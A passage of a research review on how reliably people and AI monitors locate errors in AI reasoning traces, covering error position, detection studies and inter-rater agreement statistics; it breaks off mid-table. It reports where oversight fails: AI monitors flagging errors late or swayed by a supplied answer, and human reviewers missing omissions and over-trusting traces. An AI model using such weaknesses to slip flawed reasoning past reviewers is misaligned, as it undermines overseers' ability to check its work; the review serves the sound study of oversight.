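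Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review a change to five short files. They planted one defect in the first file and a different one in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. In one defect, the documentation promised a customer discount to membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. When the file with this defect came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the defect. When it came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did.

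The other defect was a missing "break" instruction that made the program charge the wrong shipping cost for the UK. Participants found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, they had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Nearly three quarters of them thought the position of the defects had made no difference to them.

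Records of real projects give weaker evidence of the same effect. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 sets of proposed changes and found that files further down the list received fewer comments. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 sets of changes from 182 projects and found that 56.7% of files in first position later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The difference is small, and position may not be the cause, since files whose names come late in the alphabet can differ in other ways. Test files, for example, often come last.

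These results count against any general claim that people overlook what comes first. They don't settle whether people overlook early errors in reasoning traces, because Fregnan and colleagues made sure that the two faulty files were unconnected, so the last file inherited no mistakes from the first. Their experiment therefore measured attention, which corresponds to d, but not inheritance.

Their figures give a rough idea of how strong inheritance would have to be for reviewers to miss an early misreading more often than an error at the end. If no later step clashes with the error, a d of 0.61 at the start and 0.36 at the end gives miss rates of 39% and 64%. Reviewers would therefore have to catch the early misreading on the spot less than 36% of the time.

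It isn't obvious whether they would. A reviewer who has just read the task still remembers its wording at step 1, which should help. The discount defect, like this error, was a mismatch with a written requirement, and most people caught it when it came first. But the documentation was directly above the faulty code, and code reviewers know to compare the two. Someone reading step 1 of a trace doesn't yet know that the word "working" will decide the order, and may take the sentence for a harmless summary.

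### How well models recover from a bad start

When the model corrects its own mistake in the trace, for example by writing "wait, the deadline is in working days", the reviewer hardly needs to look for the error. Without such a correction, the reviewer has to find the error without that pointer.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied how a flawed opening affects models' answers. They had two small models write 64 traces for each of 60 AIME competition problems, and treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step. Such a step can be far longer than a step in the supplier trace. They cut the trace off after the first step, made the model answer immediately, and counted the step as incorrect if the answer was wrong.

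They then checked the final answers of the full traces, leaving out problems that a model always or never solved. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, final accuracy was on average 40% lower when the first step was incorrect. The drop was 43% on the hardest problems and 33% on the easiest. The measure is rough because a first step that has not yet reached the answer can also count as incorrect.

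In another experiment, the researchers inserted the mistake themselves. They took a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the final answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They then gave the model this text as its first step and let it continue. The DeepSeek model ended with the correct answer 95% of the time when the text was unaltered and 29% of the time when it contained the wrong number. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 71% to 37%.

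This experiment shows that the planted error caused the drop. However, the planted text was a nearly complete solution that led to a wrong number, so it resembled a faulty conclusion more than a misread question. The drop was much smaller on a test set that Liao and colleagues built from flawed first steps, where the worst affected of eight models lost 11.4%.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models carried an error through to the answer in 33.5% of cases when it came early, 27.4% when it came in the middle and 22.5% when it came late. But early errors also have more steps left in which to spread. Among cases with three or four steps remaining, the rates were 29% for early errors, 23% for middle ones and 31% for late ones, with no steady decline. Task difficulty mattered more than the position of the error.

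All of these results concern models. A model has to continue from a flawed opening, but a reviewer can stop, reread the task and disagree, so a person may notice an error that the model didn't recover from. Because models often fail to recover, though, many flawed openings will reach the reviewer uncorrected.

### Where errors fall and where reviewers mark them

How well reviewers check the opening steps would matter less if most errors came late. In *PROCESSBENCH*, many first errors fall within the first four steps on the easier problems and between the second and sixth on the harder ones. But those solutions average only five to nine steps, so an error at step four can be halfway through the solution. *MPBench* (2025), another collection of short solutions, has more errors at step 4 than at any other step, and the number falls gradually on either side.

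The solutions in *ProJudge* are longer, at 21 steps on average. Ai and colleagues recorded where each type of error first appeared. Overall, errors were most frequent in the first four steps and then declined. Calculation errors were spread more evenly, while reasoning errors became more frequent in later steps. A reviewer who reads only the opening carefully would therefore miss many reasoning errors.

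First errors can peak early even if models are no more likely to make mistakes at the start, because only the first mistake in each trace counts. Suppose every step has the same 10% chance of introducing a mistake. The first error would then fall on step 1 in 10% of traces but on step 10 in only 3.9%, because the nine steps before it would all have to be sound. Short traces add to the effect, since many of them end before step 10. The later rise in reasoning errors is more striking because this effect tends to make first errors less common at later steps.

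These counts also include only the errors that annotators found. If an annotator misses a mistake at step 2 and marks its consequence at step 9, the labels place the error at step 9. The labels can therefore make early errors look rarer than they are.

That is why a label after the true first error is a sign that the reviewer overlooked something. Suppose a reviewer of the supplier trace marks step 6 because they happen to know that A would have been a cheaper valid choice. They have recognized that the trace is faulty but missed the earlier error that led to step 6. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) instructs models to identify the step that derailed the reasoning, not merely the one where the failure becomes visible. AI monitors also label errors late. When Yeadon and colleagues gave monitors the correct answer, the share of faulty traces that they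 flagged too late rose from 21% to 35%.

A late label can have other explanations. The reviewer may have been looking for the decisive error, may have considered the first error harmless shorthand, or may have missed it and found a second, unrelated one. The label is good evidence of an oversight only if the instructions asked for the first error and someone has independently established where it is. Even then, the label doesn't show whether the reviewer read the opening carelessly or read it carefully and accepted it.

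Scoring every step separately can hide that a reviewer missed an early error. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of solutions to advanced maths problems, counts a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier error. By that rule, steps 1, 3, 6 and 7 of the supplier trace are incorrect, leaving aside the debatable step 4. A reviewer who marked 3, 6 and 7 would find three of the four incorrect steps but miss step 1, the only one that needs correcting.

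Stopping at the first error causes the opposite problem, because the review can't show whether later errors would have been missed. In the labelling tool for *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, marking a step as wrong disabled the buttons for all later steps. In PRM800K, an earlier collection of maths solutions with step labels, some test solutions end at the first error, leaving no later text to check.

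Suppose a trace has unrelated errors at steps 2 and 15. A reviewer who catches the error at step 2 stops there, so nobody learns whether they would have caught the one at step 15. A reviewer who misses the error at step 2 but catches the one at step 15 labels step 15, which counts as a missed early error. The data therefore show a miss at step 15 only if the reviewer misses both errors, while any miss at step 2 is recorded. Comparing early and late misses in such data would overstate how often reviewers miss early errors relative to late ones.

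Stopping at the first error is a sensible way to save annotators' time, and it avoids arguments about inherited errors. But to study how an error's position affects whether reviewers notice it, reviewers need to read to the end and mark every new error, with a separate label for steps that only inherit one.

### What a direct test would need

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that puts the same error at different points in a long AI trace and measures whether people find it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) come close in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, where they planted single errors at known steps in AI solutions and asked 50 people to find them. But they were comparing ways of presenting the reasoning, and the original solutions averaged fewer than four steps, which leaves little distance between the start and the end. They note that their results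 may depend on where the error is.

Such an experiment would have to separate the effect of an error's position from the effect of how many later steps depend on it, since early errors usually have more dependent steps. In a 100-step trace, researchers could place the same mistake at step 10 or step 60 and have ten later steps depend on it in both versions. Two more versions would match these, except that one of the ten steps would openly contradict the mistake. All four should reach the same wrong answer, because if the answers differed, an odd-looking one could prompt reviewers to recheck the beginning in some versions but not others. Reviewers would also need to see traces without errors, so that the researchers could tell whether reviewers were finding the errors or just flagging more traces.

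## How well people find errors in AI reasoning

Researchers have used three different tasks to study how people read AI reasoning: finding an error in it, deciding whether the final answer is right, and solving a problem with its help. Someone can do well at one task and badly at another. For example, a buyer might correctly reject the order in the supplier trace because £4.60 a unit seems expensive, without noticing the missing word in step 1. A good score at judging answers is therefore weak evidence that people can find errors.

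### Finding a planted error

Lim and colleagues tested error-finding most directly. They had GPT-5 solve school maths problems, factual questions and logic puzzles in six formats, then planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the solutions. They recruited 50 people from university classes. In this part of the study, each person read solutions to one problem in all six formats, and about half of the solutions contained an error. For each solution, participants named a step as faulty, answered "no error" or said they could not tell.

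The table gives the results for each format. A detection is any response to a faulty solution other than "no error". Localisation counts only the people who named a step.

| Format | Detected the error | Named the right step | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| Split into smaller questions | 24 of 26 (92%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
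| Majority answer from several attempts | 43 of 46 (93%) | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13 of 104 (12%) |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (12%) |
| Plan first, then solution | 23 of 24 (96%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Reusable template | 26 of 27 (96%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |

People nearly always noticed that something was wrong, whatever the format, but their ability to say where varied much more. Among those who named a step, almost everyone who read plain text named the right one, compared with only 57% when a plan came first. That gap is hard to attribute to chance. The gap in false alarms is much weaker evidence because it rests on two responses versus five.

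Lim and colleagues conclude that simpler traces support checking better than more structured ones. Their results only partly fit this, since people located errors almost as well when the solution was split into smaller questions. The problem may be specific to plans. A plan describes steps that the solution then carries out, so a reader who senses a problem could place it in either the plan or the solution.

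The study also compared people's performance with their preferences. Thirteen people chose the plan-first format as the most helpful overall, while 11 chose plain text and 11 chose the smaller questions. A difference of two votes out of 50 is weak evidence that people prefer a format in which they perform worse, but they clearly didn't favour the one in which they performed best.

People often found the step with the error without understanding what was wrong. Across all formats, those who named the right step then chose the right type of error in only 43 of 109 cases. In a separate task that used sound solutions, people disagreed about which step mattered most for the answer. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

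The high detection rates are probably partly due to the study's design. Someone who reads six solutions to the same problem can find an error by noticing a number that appears in only one of them, which a reviewer with a single trace cannot do. Lim and colleagues shuffled the order of the formats, so this advantage should not have favoured any one format.

### What people overlook

The errors in that experiment all appeared in the text, but in their study of moral judgements, Park and colleagues also planted omissions, which were the hardest to spot. Each explanation ended with a verdict that an action was acceptable or unacceptable. Half of the verdicts matched human annotators' label for the scenario, and half contradicted it. The table shows how often people reported an error in each case.

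| Explanation | Verdict matched the label | Verdict was the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |

A wrong verdict made people more suspicious of all explanations, including sound ones. It did not make them better at telling explanations with omissions from sound ones, as the gap in how often they reported a problem was 27 percentage points when the verdict was right and 21 when it was wrong. Some of the reports about sound explanations may have been reasonable, since a person who rejects the verdict can infer that something went wrong before it.

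The supplier trace has a missing word and a plausible order, so it most resembles an omission with an acceptable verdict, which about seven in ten people missed. The comparison is loose, because moral judgements leave more room for disagreement than delivery dates do. But it illustrates why reviewers can't rely on the outcome to prompt them to look for what is missing.

People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who read sound explanations, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale. The average was 1.99 among people who flagged an error in a flawed explanation.

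Reviewers may have missed omissions partly because of how the question was worded. Park and colleagues asked whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", and a skipped premise is not clearly either. When they asked an AI judge a similarly general question, it caught 31% of omissions. When they gave it definitions of all three error types, it caught 79%, and its false alarm rate stayed at 20%. Telling it to look for missing premises raised detection to 90% but false alarms to 50%. They did not test these instructions on people, so it is unknown whether human reviewers would improve as much.

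### Judging whether the answer is right

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals from fields such as finance, healthcare and technology to judge AI responses to 15 critical-thinking questions. Each response contained a short analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven responses, the researchers made the conclusion wrong but left the analysis unchanged, so a reader who followed the analysis could have noticed the mismatch.

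People often missed the mismatch. The researchers divided the responses into three groups by length and estimated the chance that a participant would judge each kind correctly:

| Length | AI wrong (95% interval) | AI right (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The evidence for the peak in the middle, which the paper's title refers to, is weak. The intervals for wrong responses overlap. The researchers also sorted 15 different responses into three length groups afterwards, rather than writing the same response at three lengths. Each group had only two or three wrong responses, so a single easy question could have produced the peak. Even the "long" responses were no more than 150 words, which takes about 38 seconds to read.

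A firmer result is that people accepted many wrong conclusions even when the whole text fitted in a paragraph. Their detection rates were far below those in Lim and colleagues' experiment, although both experiments used short texts, so brevity alone evidently doesn't make errors easy to find. All of the errors were in the conclusion, so the experiment shows that people can miss errors at the end but provides no evidence about errors near the start.

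The responses in that study were explanations written for a reader, whereas *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested raw reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers chose 125 high-school graduates who knew enough science to follow an argument but probably not enough to solve the problems, which came from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group of 25 saw only the answers, and each of the other four groups also saw a different kind of supporting text.

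| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Raw reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

People who saw raw reasoning traces accepted more right answers than people who saw no reasoning, but no more wrong ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. That description fits the one-sided arguments better, because people who saw those did accept more wrong answers, although with 25 people in a group the increase could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that seeing the reasoning did not help people reject wrong answers.

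After each problem, Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When people said that a raw trace had helped, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they said it had not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. As in the older research on contradictions in expository texts, people's feeling of having understood was a poor guide to how well they had judged.

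Participants may not have read the traces closely. The study was meant to take about 20 minutes, which allows at most two and a half minutes per problem, enough to read about 600 words. The paper's example trace, for a single integral, would take most of that time to read. Participants with longer traces must have skimmed them or taken longer than planned. The experiment therefore resembles ordinary use fairly well, but it is a poor measure of how many errors careful reviewers could find.

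### Solving a problem with the trace to hand

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment that used full traces but did not directly test error-finding. Its 559 participants worked on ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and could consult an AI model. One group saw only the AI's answers, another saw each answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw a full trace and could then press a button to see the answer.

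The researchers had selected problems on which the AI got five out of ten right. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored about 5, and any score above that is a net gain from overruling the AI. People who saw only answers averaged 6.2 and those who saw summaries averaged 6.1, a net gain of about one correct answer. People who saw full traces averaged 5.5, a net gain of about half a correct answer.

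The low score with full traces is hard to interpret because that group used a different model. The researchers needed one that would reveal its whole trace, so they chose gpt-oss-20b, while the other groups used GPT-5. The two models scored the same on the chosen problems, but one may have written more convincing arguments for its wrong answers. The full-trace group was also the only one that had to press a button to get the answer. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised people's trust in the AI from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale but did not improve their scores.

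All three groups were overconfident, believing they had solved about eight problems. Their confidence in each answer, rated from 0 to 100, averaged only five to seven points higher when they were right than when they were wrong. If reviewers' confidence is this uninformative, asking how sure they are will do little to separate their good judgements from their bad ones.

People's own accounts help explain these results. In the full-trace group, 35% said they relied mainly on the AI for answers, and 21% said they worked out their own answer before comparing it with the AI's reasoning. About 10% found the traces a burden, and some of them asked the model for a shorter version.

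Full traces did not raise workload ratings in the study by Fernandes and colleagues, whereas Bhambri and colleagues found raw traces by far the most demanding kind of text in their study. The two results are compatible if people can avoid the effort of reading the traces closely. Fernandes and colleagues required participants to send the AI a message for each problem, but not to read the reply closely. Sessions in the full-trace group were eight minutes shorter on average than those in the summary group, although time spent waiting for the models may account for some of the difference.

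### From a few steps to thousands of words

The evidence on locating errors comes from solutions that average fewer than four steps, and such short solutions make guessing unusually effective. Somebody who knows that a four-step solution contains an error, and picks a step at random, will be right a quarter of the time. Let k be the share of people who really know where the error is, and suppose that the rest guess among s steps. The share who name the right step is then

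k + (1 − k)/s.

In the plan-first format, 57% named the right step. With s = 4, this means k, the share who knew where the error was, is 43%. In a 100-step trace, guessing would add almost nothing, so the same k would give a score of about 43%. The plain format's score would hardly change, since its 95% corresponds to a k of 94%. Both calculations generously assume that people would be as likely to know where the error was in 100 steps as in four.

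False alarms, by contrast, would accumulate over a long trace. People wrongly flagged two of 26 sound solutions, a rate of about 2% per step. At that rate, they would wrongly flag about six in seven sound 100-step traces. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only two responses.

The share of faulty material in the experiments is also unnaturally high. Lim and colleagues planted errors in about half of their solutions, and about half of the AI's answers were wrong in the studies by Friedman, Palod, Fernandes and their colleagues. Suppose a reviewer detects about 92% of faulty traces and wrongly flags about 8% of sound ones, as in the plain format, but only 20 of 1,000 traces are faulty. The reviewer will flag about 18 faulty traces and 75 sound ones, so about four in five flags will be false alarms. In the experiment, 22 of 24 flags were correct. A real reviewer's rates would probably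 differ, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

Park and colleagues avoided part of this problem by showing each person only one explanation, so nobody could learn how common errors were. But they still asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Someone reading a trace for another purpose isn't asked this and may never consider it.

Planted errors differ from the ones models make themselves. Lim and colleagues used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, which ruled out 113 of the 140 they tried. Models make more mistakes on problems that are hard for them, and reviewers are more likely to struggle with those problems too. A planted error can also be easier to notice. If a researcher changes one number but not the later steps, the trace contradicts itself, as the responses in Friedman and colleagues' study did. When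 a model makes its own mistake, it usually carries the mistake into the later steps, so they are consistent with it.

One difference can make the experiments harder than real reviewing, because an error planted in an otherwise tidy solution comes without warning signs. A model that has gone wrong by itself may hedge, go back or try several methods, which can show a reader where to look.

These differences make the percentages poor predictors of how well people find errors in traces of thousands of words. Difficulty noticing omissions is more likely to carry over, because a longer trace puts even more text between the reader and the task. Overconfidence probably also carries over, since it appeared in all three of Fernandes and colleagues' groups, regardless of what each group read.

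The ranking of formats is much less certain. A plan that only hinders readers of a four-step solution could be valuable in a 100-step trace, where they need a way to find the parts that matter. Reviewers of long traces can't rely on the advantage Friedman and colleagues found for medium-length text, because an average AIME trace from the small model discussed earlier is almost 60 times as long as the longest response in their study.

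### Would experts do better?

None of these five experiments selected specialists in the subject of the reasoning, and Palod and colleagues deliberately recruited people without the expertise to check the answers. Specialists would probably find more errors, because they can recompute a result, recognise a misused formula, or notice the absence of a condition that problems of that type normally include.

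The experiments give only hints about how much prior knowledge helps reviewers. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, the 39 people who had taken the LSAT before scored slightly lower than the rest (5.6 against just under 6), so experience with such problems was no advantage. Palod and colleagues asked people before each problem whether they knew the answer. Those who said they immediately knew it judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly when they saw no reasoning and 64% when they saw the raw trace. The two groups were different people, and they rated their own knowledge, so this is only weak evidence that reading a trace can lead a knowledgeable person to abandon a correct judgement.

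The well-qualified annotators who label traces for research offer another comparison, but their labels alone can't show what share of errors they catch. Researchers usually score everyone else against those labels, so an error that all of the annotators missed isn't counted as an error.

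## How far reviewers agree on where reasoning goes wrong

If two qualified people read the same trace and name different steps as the first error, at least one of them is wrong, unless the trace allows more than one defensible answer. Researchers can therefore learn something about how reliable reviewers are, without knowing where the error is, by measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent reviewers give the same judgement.

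### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same label. It can be high just because one label is much more common than the other. If two reviewers each choose 95 of 100 traces at random and label them "sound", they will agree on about 90 of the 100.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

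Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would match if they assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually do. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two reviewers judge 100 traces, most of which look sound to them, and then another 100 with many more faults. In each set, they disagree about six traces, with each reviewer flagging three that the other passes.

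| | Mostly sound traces | Evenly mixed traces |
|---|---|---|
| Both say sound | 92 | 47 |
| Both say faulty | 2 | 47 |
| They disagree | 6 | 6 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |

In the first set, each reviewer calls 95 traces sound and 5 faulty, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37. In the second set, each reviewer calls 50 traces sound and 50 faulty, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.94 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.88.

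The low kappa in the first set reflects real disagreement, since reviewers agreed on only two of the eight traces that at least one of them flagged. In the second set, they agreed on 47 of 53 flagged traces. But kappa also depends on how common errors are, so kappas from very different sets of traces are hard to compare.

Real labels can fall between these two cases. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) reported how often two people agreed on whether short AI answers contained a factual error. On 102 answers to questions that required combining several facts, the two people agreed 94.1% of the time, nearly the same rate as in the example, and kappa was 0.83. Nearly three quarters of the answers to such questions contained an error, so chance agreement was higher than in an even split but much lower than in a set where 95%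 of items get the same label.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers. Fleiss' kappa does so for three or more, as long as every item gets the same number of judgements. Krippendorff's alpha also works when judgements are missing or the number of reviewers varies. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If the labels have an order, as step numbers do, alpha can count labels that are close together as a smaller disagreement than labels that are far apart. By a common rule of thumb, judgements are reliable if alpha is above 0.8.

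### Agreeing on a step

Two reviewers who agree that a trace is faulty may still disagree about where the fault is. Exact-step agreement is how often they name the same step. Some researchers also report how often the reviewers' choices are close, usually within one step of each other.

Two people who each picked a step at random from a trace of n steps would pick the same one with probability 1/n. They would pick the same step or adjacent steps with probability (3n − 2)/n², because every step has two neighbours except the first and last, which have one each.

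| Steps | Same step by chance | Within one step by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 52% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% |
| 20 | 5% | 14.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% |

Reviewers are less likely to pick the same step by chance in a longer trace, because they have more steps to choose from. Exact-step agreement of 50% is therefore stronger evidence of real agreement in a long trace. Correcting for chance reduces it to 0.38 in a five-step trace and 0.49 in a 100-step one.

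The table probably understates chance agreement, since reviewers don't pick steps at random. If they both expect errors to come early, or both look where the model writes "wait", they will match more often even without understanding the error. Measured agreement also depends on how the trace is divided into steps. Two reviewers who mark neighbouring sentences in a paragraph are counted as disagreeing if each sentence is a step, but as agreeing if the whole paragraph is one step.

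A tolerance of one step partly allows for this, but the number of steps between a reviewer's mark and the error is a crude measure of how wrong the reviewer is. In the supplier trace, the first error is the misread deadline in step 1. A reviewer who marked step 2, which correctly copies the suppliers' prices and delivery times, would be within the tolerance. A reviewer who marked step 3, which rules out supplier A because of the misread deadline, would be outside it, despite being much closer to the problem.

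### Agreement falls as problems get harder

Some of the best data on how far experts agree comes from *PROCESSBENCH*. Zheng and colleagues asked three experts to identify the first wrong step in each maths solution or say there was none. If the three did not all agree, the researchers added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth, until three agreed. They discarded any solution on which no three of the five agreed.

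The table covers the solutions they kept. The four sets of problems run from grade-school maths (GSM8K) to the hardest olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH).

| Problem set | Average steps, faulty / sound | First three agreed, faulty | First three agreed, sound | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.3 / 5.1 | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 6.8 / 6.0 | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
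| OlympiadBench | 8.9 / 8.7 | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 / 7.4 | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

The experts agreed less often on faulty solutions than on sound ones partly because they had to agree on which step was wrong, not only on whether there was an error. Three random choices from nine steps would all match about once in 81 attempts, so the experts did far better than chance even on the hardest set. But on that set, the first three experts still disagreed about more than half of the faulty solutions, and 26.6% of the faulty solutions needed a fifth expert.

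These figures overstate how often the experts agreed, because the researchers discarded about 30% of all solutions for lack of agreement. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions, or about 46% of all solutions if the discarded ones count as disagreements. The experts all knew mathematics at a doctoral level and could see a reference answer, and the solutions averaged fewer than nine steps.

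Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include particularly challenging problems, which professional trace reviewers can't skip. The discards also affect every score that later researchers compute from these labels, because the labels test a checker only on errors whose location at least three experts agreed on.

Agreement fell as the solutions became longer, but length alone does not explain the decline. Faulty solutions in Omni-MATH are slightly shorter than those in OlympiadBench, and sound ones are more than a step shorter. Agreement was still about five percentage points lower on Omni-MATH for both kinds of solution. The difficulty of the problems is the likelier cause, at least between those two sets. Across the other sets, difficulty and length rise together, so the data can't separate their effects.

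The last column of the table shows that a correct answer often follows a faulty step, so reviewers can't settle their disagreements by checking the final answer.

### Whether there is an error, and where

An expert who names a faulty step in *PROCESSBENCH* makes two judgements, that the solution is faulty and where the fault lies. Yeadon and colleagues measured agreement on each judgement separately. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The errors in the resulting 237 traces were the models' own, not planted by researchers.

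Before the main study, six annotators used worked examples and a training video from the lead author to independently label 18 traces that were not part of it. In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces, and the researchers compared their labels with a second set that two AI models produced by debating each trace. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 challenged it, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing both the challenge and a separate label from GPT-5.5.

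| Question | Pairs of annotators in the pilot | Physicists and AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Which step is the first error? | 43.4% | 51.4% |
| Which step, within one step? | 64.3% | not given |

Annotators agree slightly less on whether the reasoning contains an error than on whether the answer is correct, and much less on which step is wrong. The 51.4% agreement on the step covers only traces for which both the physicists and the AI models named one. Random choices would have matched 15.1% of the time, so agreement corrected for chance is about 0.43.

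The pilot percentages are not directly comparable with those from *PROCESSBENCH*, because two people are more likely to agree than three. If each expert independently found the correct step 78% of the time, two would both find it 61% of the time, but three would all find it only 47% of the time. The pilot's 43.4% for pairs is therefore weaker agreement than the 47.8% for groups of three on Omni-MATH. But Zheng and colleagues had already removed the most disputed solutions, which would raise agreement, and the pilot is small.

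Annotators in the pilot also judged whether each trace was coherent and what type of error it contained. A single rating made up 92.2% of their coherence judgments. Two people who each chose that rating so often would agree at least 85% of the time by chance, so high raw agreement on coherence would have meant little. Three quarters of the error-type labels fell into two categories. The researchers dropped both questions.

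When the annotators discussed their labels, the largest source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues responded with their rule that false claims count as errors but abandoned approaches don't. The disagreement is more about definitions than physics, and it will arise more often in longer traces because they contain more abandoned attempts.

The lead author then settled the remaining disputes, a process called adjudication, by comparing the two sets of labels without knowing which came from people and which from AI, and by consulting other AI models. In the final set, 130 traces reached the correct answer without an error, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the correct answer despite a faulty step. For 42 of the 237 traces, the label was the lead author's own decision. Those 42 include 16 of the 24 traces with a correct answer and faulty reasoning,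 the group that matters most to somebody who cannot rely on the answer. The evidence about that group therefore depends heavily on one person's judgement.

Most of the errors in those 24 traces had little effect. Eight were in an exploratory branch or were repaired before the end. Seven were in side remarks, and seven were mistakes in numbers or algebra that didn't change the result. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for their correct answer. In one, the question was whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a particular resonance frequency. The model's answer, "down", was correct, but its argument was only that the amplitude falls. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

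The 24 traces make up about 16% of those with correct answers, compared with 52% on the hardest set in *PROCESSBENCH*. The physics study used newer, stronger models, but the two teams also defined errors differently. Zheng and colleagues counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity. Yeadon and colleagues did not mark a plausible claim as false just because the model had omitted its proof. Two reviewers who both understood a solution perfectly could therefore disagree if each followed a different team's rules.

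### Where AI monitors place the error

Yeadon and colleagues also used eight AI models as monitors to check each trace for errors and identify the first faulty step. Each monitor checked every trace twice, once without the reference answer and once with it. The table shows where the monitors flagged errors in the 107 faulty traces.

| Monitor's verdict | Without the answer | With the correct answer |
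|---|---|---|
| Flagged too early | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Flagged the right step | 26.1% | 37.8% |
| Flagged too late | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Did not flag a step | 38.3% | 16.5% |

Without the answer, monitors flagged too late more often than too early. If the first error comes early in a trace, most of the other steps come after it, so even random flags would usually be late. The late flags alone therefore don't show that monitors tend to notice an error only through its consequences.

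When monitors were given the reference answer, they flagged more of the faulty traces, but late flags rose by two thirds while early ones fell. The researchers suggest that the monitors may have worked backwards from the conclusion and stopped before reaching the source of the error. They did not test this explanation directly, but a further experiment with false reference answers confirmed that the supplied answer strongly affects the verdict.

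Allowing a tolerance of one step raised the monitors' scores, but the increase wasn't evidence of more skill. When they had no reference answer, their success rate rose by 11 percentage points, while the rate for randomly placed flags rose by nearly 14. The tolerance may also inflate agreement between people. It raised agreement in the pilot by 21 points, but on ten-step traces it would raise chance agreement by 18.

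Some of the monitors' apparent mistakes may be due to uncertain labels. On the 19 traces for which the physicists, the AI debate and the final label all named the same step, monitors without the answer found that step 38% of the time, compared with 26% on all faulty traces. Monitors with the answer found it 63% of the time, compared with 38%. But everyone probably agreed on these 19 errors because they were easier to see, so uncertain labels probably don't explain the whole gap.

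### Clear tasks and contested ones

Reviewers can agree almost perfectly on some tasks. *BIG-Bench Mistake*, the dataset released with *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, contains traces that an older Google model, PaLM 2, wrote for simple puzzles. For four of the five kinds of puzzle, at least three people with guidelines but no special expertise looked for the first mistake in each trace. The researchers labelled the fifth kind mostly with a program.

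In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) found much lower agreement on *REVEAL*, a dataset of AI answers to general-knowledge questions, such as which of two states has the larger population. Five people checked each step that stated a fact against passages from Wikipedia, and five judged whether each logical step followed from the earlier ones.

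| Dataset and task | Average steps | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
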